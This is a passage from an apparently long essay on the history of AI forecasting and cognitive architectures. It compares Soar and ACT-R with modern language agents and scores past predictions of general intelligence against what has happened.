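The 10% dates in the other two surveys were 2020 for passing a Turing test and 2022 for doing most human professions. Neither event had happened by its date, so both forecasts also score 0.01. Such low scores were easy to get, since a forecast of 0% would have scored a perfect 0.

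The forecasts for later dates could still be scored early if a judge decided that Fable 5.2 met Kruel's wording. The median forecast of 50% by 2035 would then score 0.25, and the median forecast of 90% by 2070 would score 0.01.

Even if Laird had published figures in these collections, they could not have shown whether he was well calibrated. Calibration means that events a person calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many separate events, but three dates from one person all concern a single event. Adding Kruel's other respondents wouldn't help, because they were forecasting the same event.

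### Trained networks or designed architectures

Soar's founders bet that general intelligence would come from a carefully designed architecture, which would get its knowledge from programmers, instruction and chunking. The broadest systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which got most of their knowledge when companies trained them on existing data. On one reading, this shows that the founders chose the wrong route.

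The order of events supports that reading. Soar had goals, memory and a control loop from the 1980s, but its agents stayed narrow because people had to supply their knowledge. Language models could discuss a huge range of subjects before engineers had given them much lasting memory or many ways to act. If a good control loop had been the main thing missing, Soar should have been the broader system.

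On the other reading, networks supplied the knowledge that Soar had lacked, and engineers then had to rebuild much of the rest. A language agent is a network surrounded by ordinary software that keeps records, chooses the network's input, runs tools and handles failures. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: the initial training on data, reinforcement learning, extra computation when the model answers, and "agent scaffolding", meaning this surrounding software. So the software matters, but the other three drivers concern the network itself.

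An agent may resemble Soar even if its designers did not draw on Soar. Sumers et al., in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, acknowledge drawing on older AI and cognitive science. They describe a language agent as a set of memories, a set of actions and a decision process that chooses among the actions, which could also describe Soar. But they used this description largely to organise agents that others had already built, so it cannot have inspired those agents. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that designers have already used many older models in successful agents and should use more.

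Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, tried to separate descent from resemblance. They compared ten older architectures with eight general software frameworks and 42 more specialised modern systems, and coded each likeness in two ways. One code records the relationship:

- documented descent from the older architecture;
- a similar working structure;
- a different solution to the same problem;
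- a resemblance with no evidence of transfer.

The other code records depth, from a shared label such as "reflection" up to a mechanism that changes its own future behaviour through experience.

Fan and Lan looked for modern versions of Soar's path from impasse to subgoal to learned rule. They found the pieces in separate systems, but none of the systems they reviewed connected all the steps as Soar does. PALADIN classifies errors from software tools and retrieves a remedy. Shepherd lets an agent branch off, try something and go back. Reflexion changes an agent's later behaviour after a failure.

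An agent might fail to book a flight because it typed the date in the wrong format, then write itself a note to reverse the day and month. It may then follow the note on a site where the original format was correct. A chunk would include the facts the lesson depended on, if the agent had represented them properly.

ACT-R's case is similar. Several systems learn from experience what to store and retrieve, but Fan and Lan found none with a single rule that combines a memory's activation, the time needed to recall it and the value of acting on it.

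In their main comparison, Fan and Lan mark a likeness as documented descent for only one architecture family, belief–desire–intention, in which an agent commits to a plan until it has reason to reconsider. They also list a few explicit links, including LLM-ACTR, which connects a language model with ACT-R. On this evidence, most of the resemblance to Soar and ACT-R comes from engineers facing similar problems rather than following the older designs.

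Newell's group deserves some credit for understanding the problems. If people who weren't copying Soar keep finding that agents need to try things safely and retain what they learn, those needs are probably real. However, saved states and error recovery are also standard in ordinary software, so the resemblance to Soar may come more from operating systems than from theories of the mind.

Fan and Lan call their codes provisional. One person assigned the codes, which describe the most developed example of each mechanism rather than the typical agent. Fan and Lan do not claim that filling the remaining gaps would improve performance. They first found six gaps but dropped one after learning that a system called GraSP already combined the relevant parts. GraSP chooses skills partly by past success, checks each step, attempts a limited repair and makes a new plan if the repair fails.

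A better test of the two readings would be to remove the surrounding software from a strong network, then put a weak network into the best software, and compare how much each change lowers performance. One complication is that some of the control that architects used to design by hand can come from training, as Mollick's literature course suggests. For that course, Fable had critic agents review every word and fact-checkers compare the claims with sources. A Soar programmer in the 1980s would have had to write rules for that division of labour. Fable organised it from a general request, although it needed software that let it run other agents.

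The first reading better explains the breadth of current systems. The second explains part of how they sustain long tasks, and supports Rosenbloom's prediction that networks would need to be combined with other abilities. Whether current systems need a fixed, hand-designed architecture for this is unsettled.

### What general ability turned out to require

The 1987 Soar paper was partly wrong to expect few extensions, since Soar later gained new kinds of memory and learning. The paper's preference for a few general mechanisms has held up better than its choice of mechanisms. A transformer uses the same basic operations on every subject, and its builders get new abilities mainly by training it further. Newell's group had hoped for something similar from productions and chunking.

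Anderson held that competence builds up gradually from many small units. Training a neural network also proceeds by a very large number of small adjustments, which fits this view. But his units were facts and rules that a psychologist could write down and test, and the numbers in a network aren't facts or rules of that kind. A capable network therefore doesn't show that he was right about people.

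Yang and Bringsjord had claimed that ordinary computation would never be enough. Their comparison with a toddler's conversation was reasonable evidence in 2003, but programs running on ordinary computers can now converse at least that well.

### How other forecasters did

Other researchers besides Simon made forecasts that proved too early. Muehlhauser collected a series of them by the mathematician I. J. Good, who expected machines to start designing better machines. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided that it happened within a century. That put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected date had slipped by sixteen years in eight years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence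 would be substantially solved "within a generation", which was also too early.

Some computer scientists were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. No such machine existed by 2022, so the first two groups were wrong and the third was right. The third group's forecast could have failed, since such a machine in 2000 would have disproved it.

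Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer than Simon to predicting the route AI would take. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This describes a neural network well, although today's networks run as programs on digital machines. His forecast about timing was also cautious, but people could check it. Two years later he still expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

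Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a collection of AI predictions in 2012, and Muehlhauser later sorted 65 individual forecasts from it. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who formed in the 1990s, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. That leaves 19. (Muehlhauser prints 29 for the remainder, but his total and his statement that the three groups make up about 70% both require 19.)

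This collection includes only people who made forecasts, so the architecture builders look unusually reticent beside it. It also reflects who assembled it. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did the searching, and that institute created LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Searchers who knew the Soar community might have found other statements. AI publications in general are a fairer comparison, and most of them gave no date either.

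### Was the caution insight?

The 1987 Soar paper gave no date for general intelligence, so its timing would not have been wrong if a generally intelligent machine had appeared in 1995, and won't be if none appears until 2100. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom avoided Simon's error, but they can't claim to have foreseen the actual pace of AI. The computer scientists who said "more than 50 years" in 1972 can claim a little more foresight, because an earlier arrival would have proved them wrong.

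The Soar group's actual commitments are better evidence of insight. The group gave rough dates for faster matching, where they knew which improvements to try, but not for general intelligence, where they were still finding new gaps. In 1987 they also warned that there was "no assurance" the architecture was complete. That warning could have proved overcautious if Soar had acquired its missing abilities without changes to the architecture, but its builders had to extend it.

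Cautious forecasts can also be wrong. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of recent progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months is a short period, and the comparison can't show what someone should have expected in 1987.

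The Soar group was much less cautious about method. In 1991 its members committed to a single architecture without saying what result would make them try another approach.
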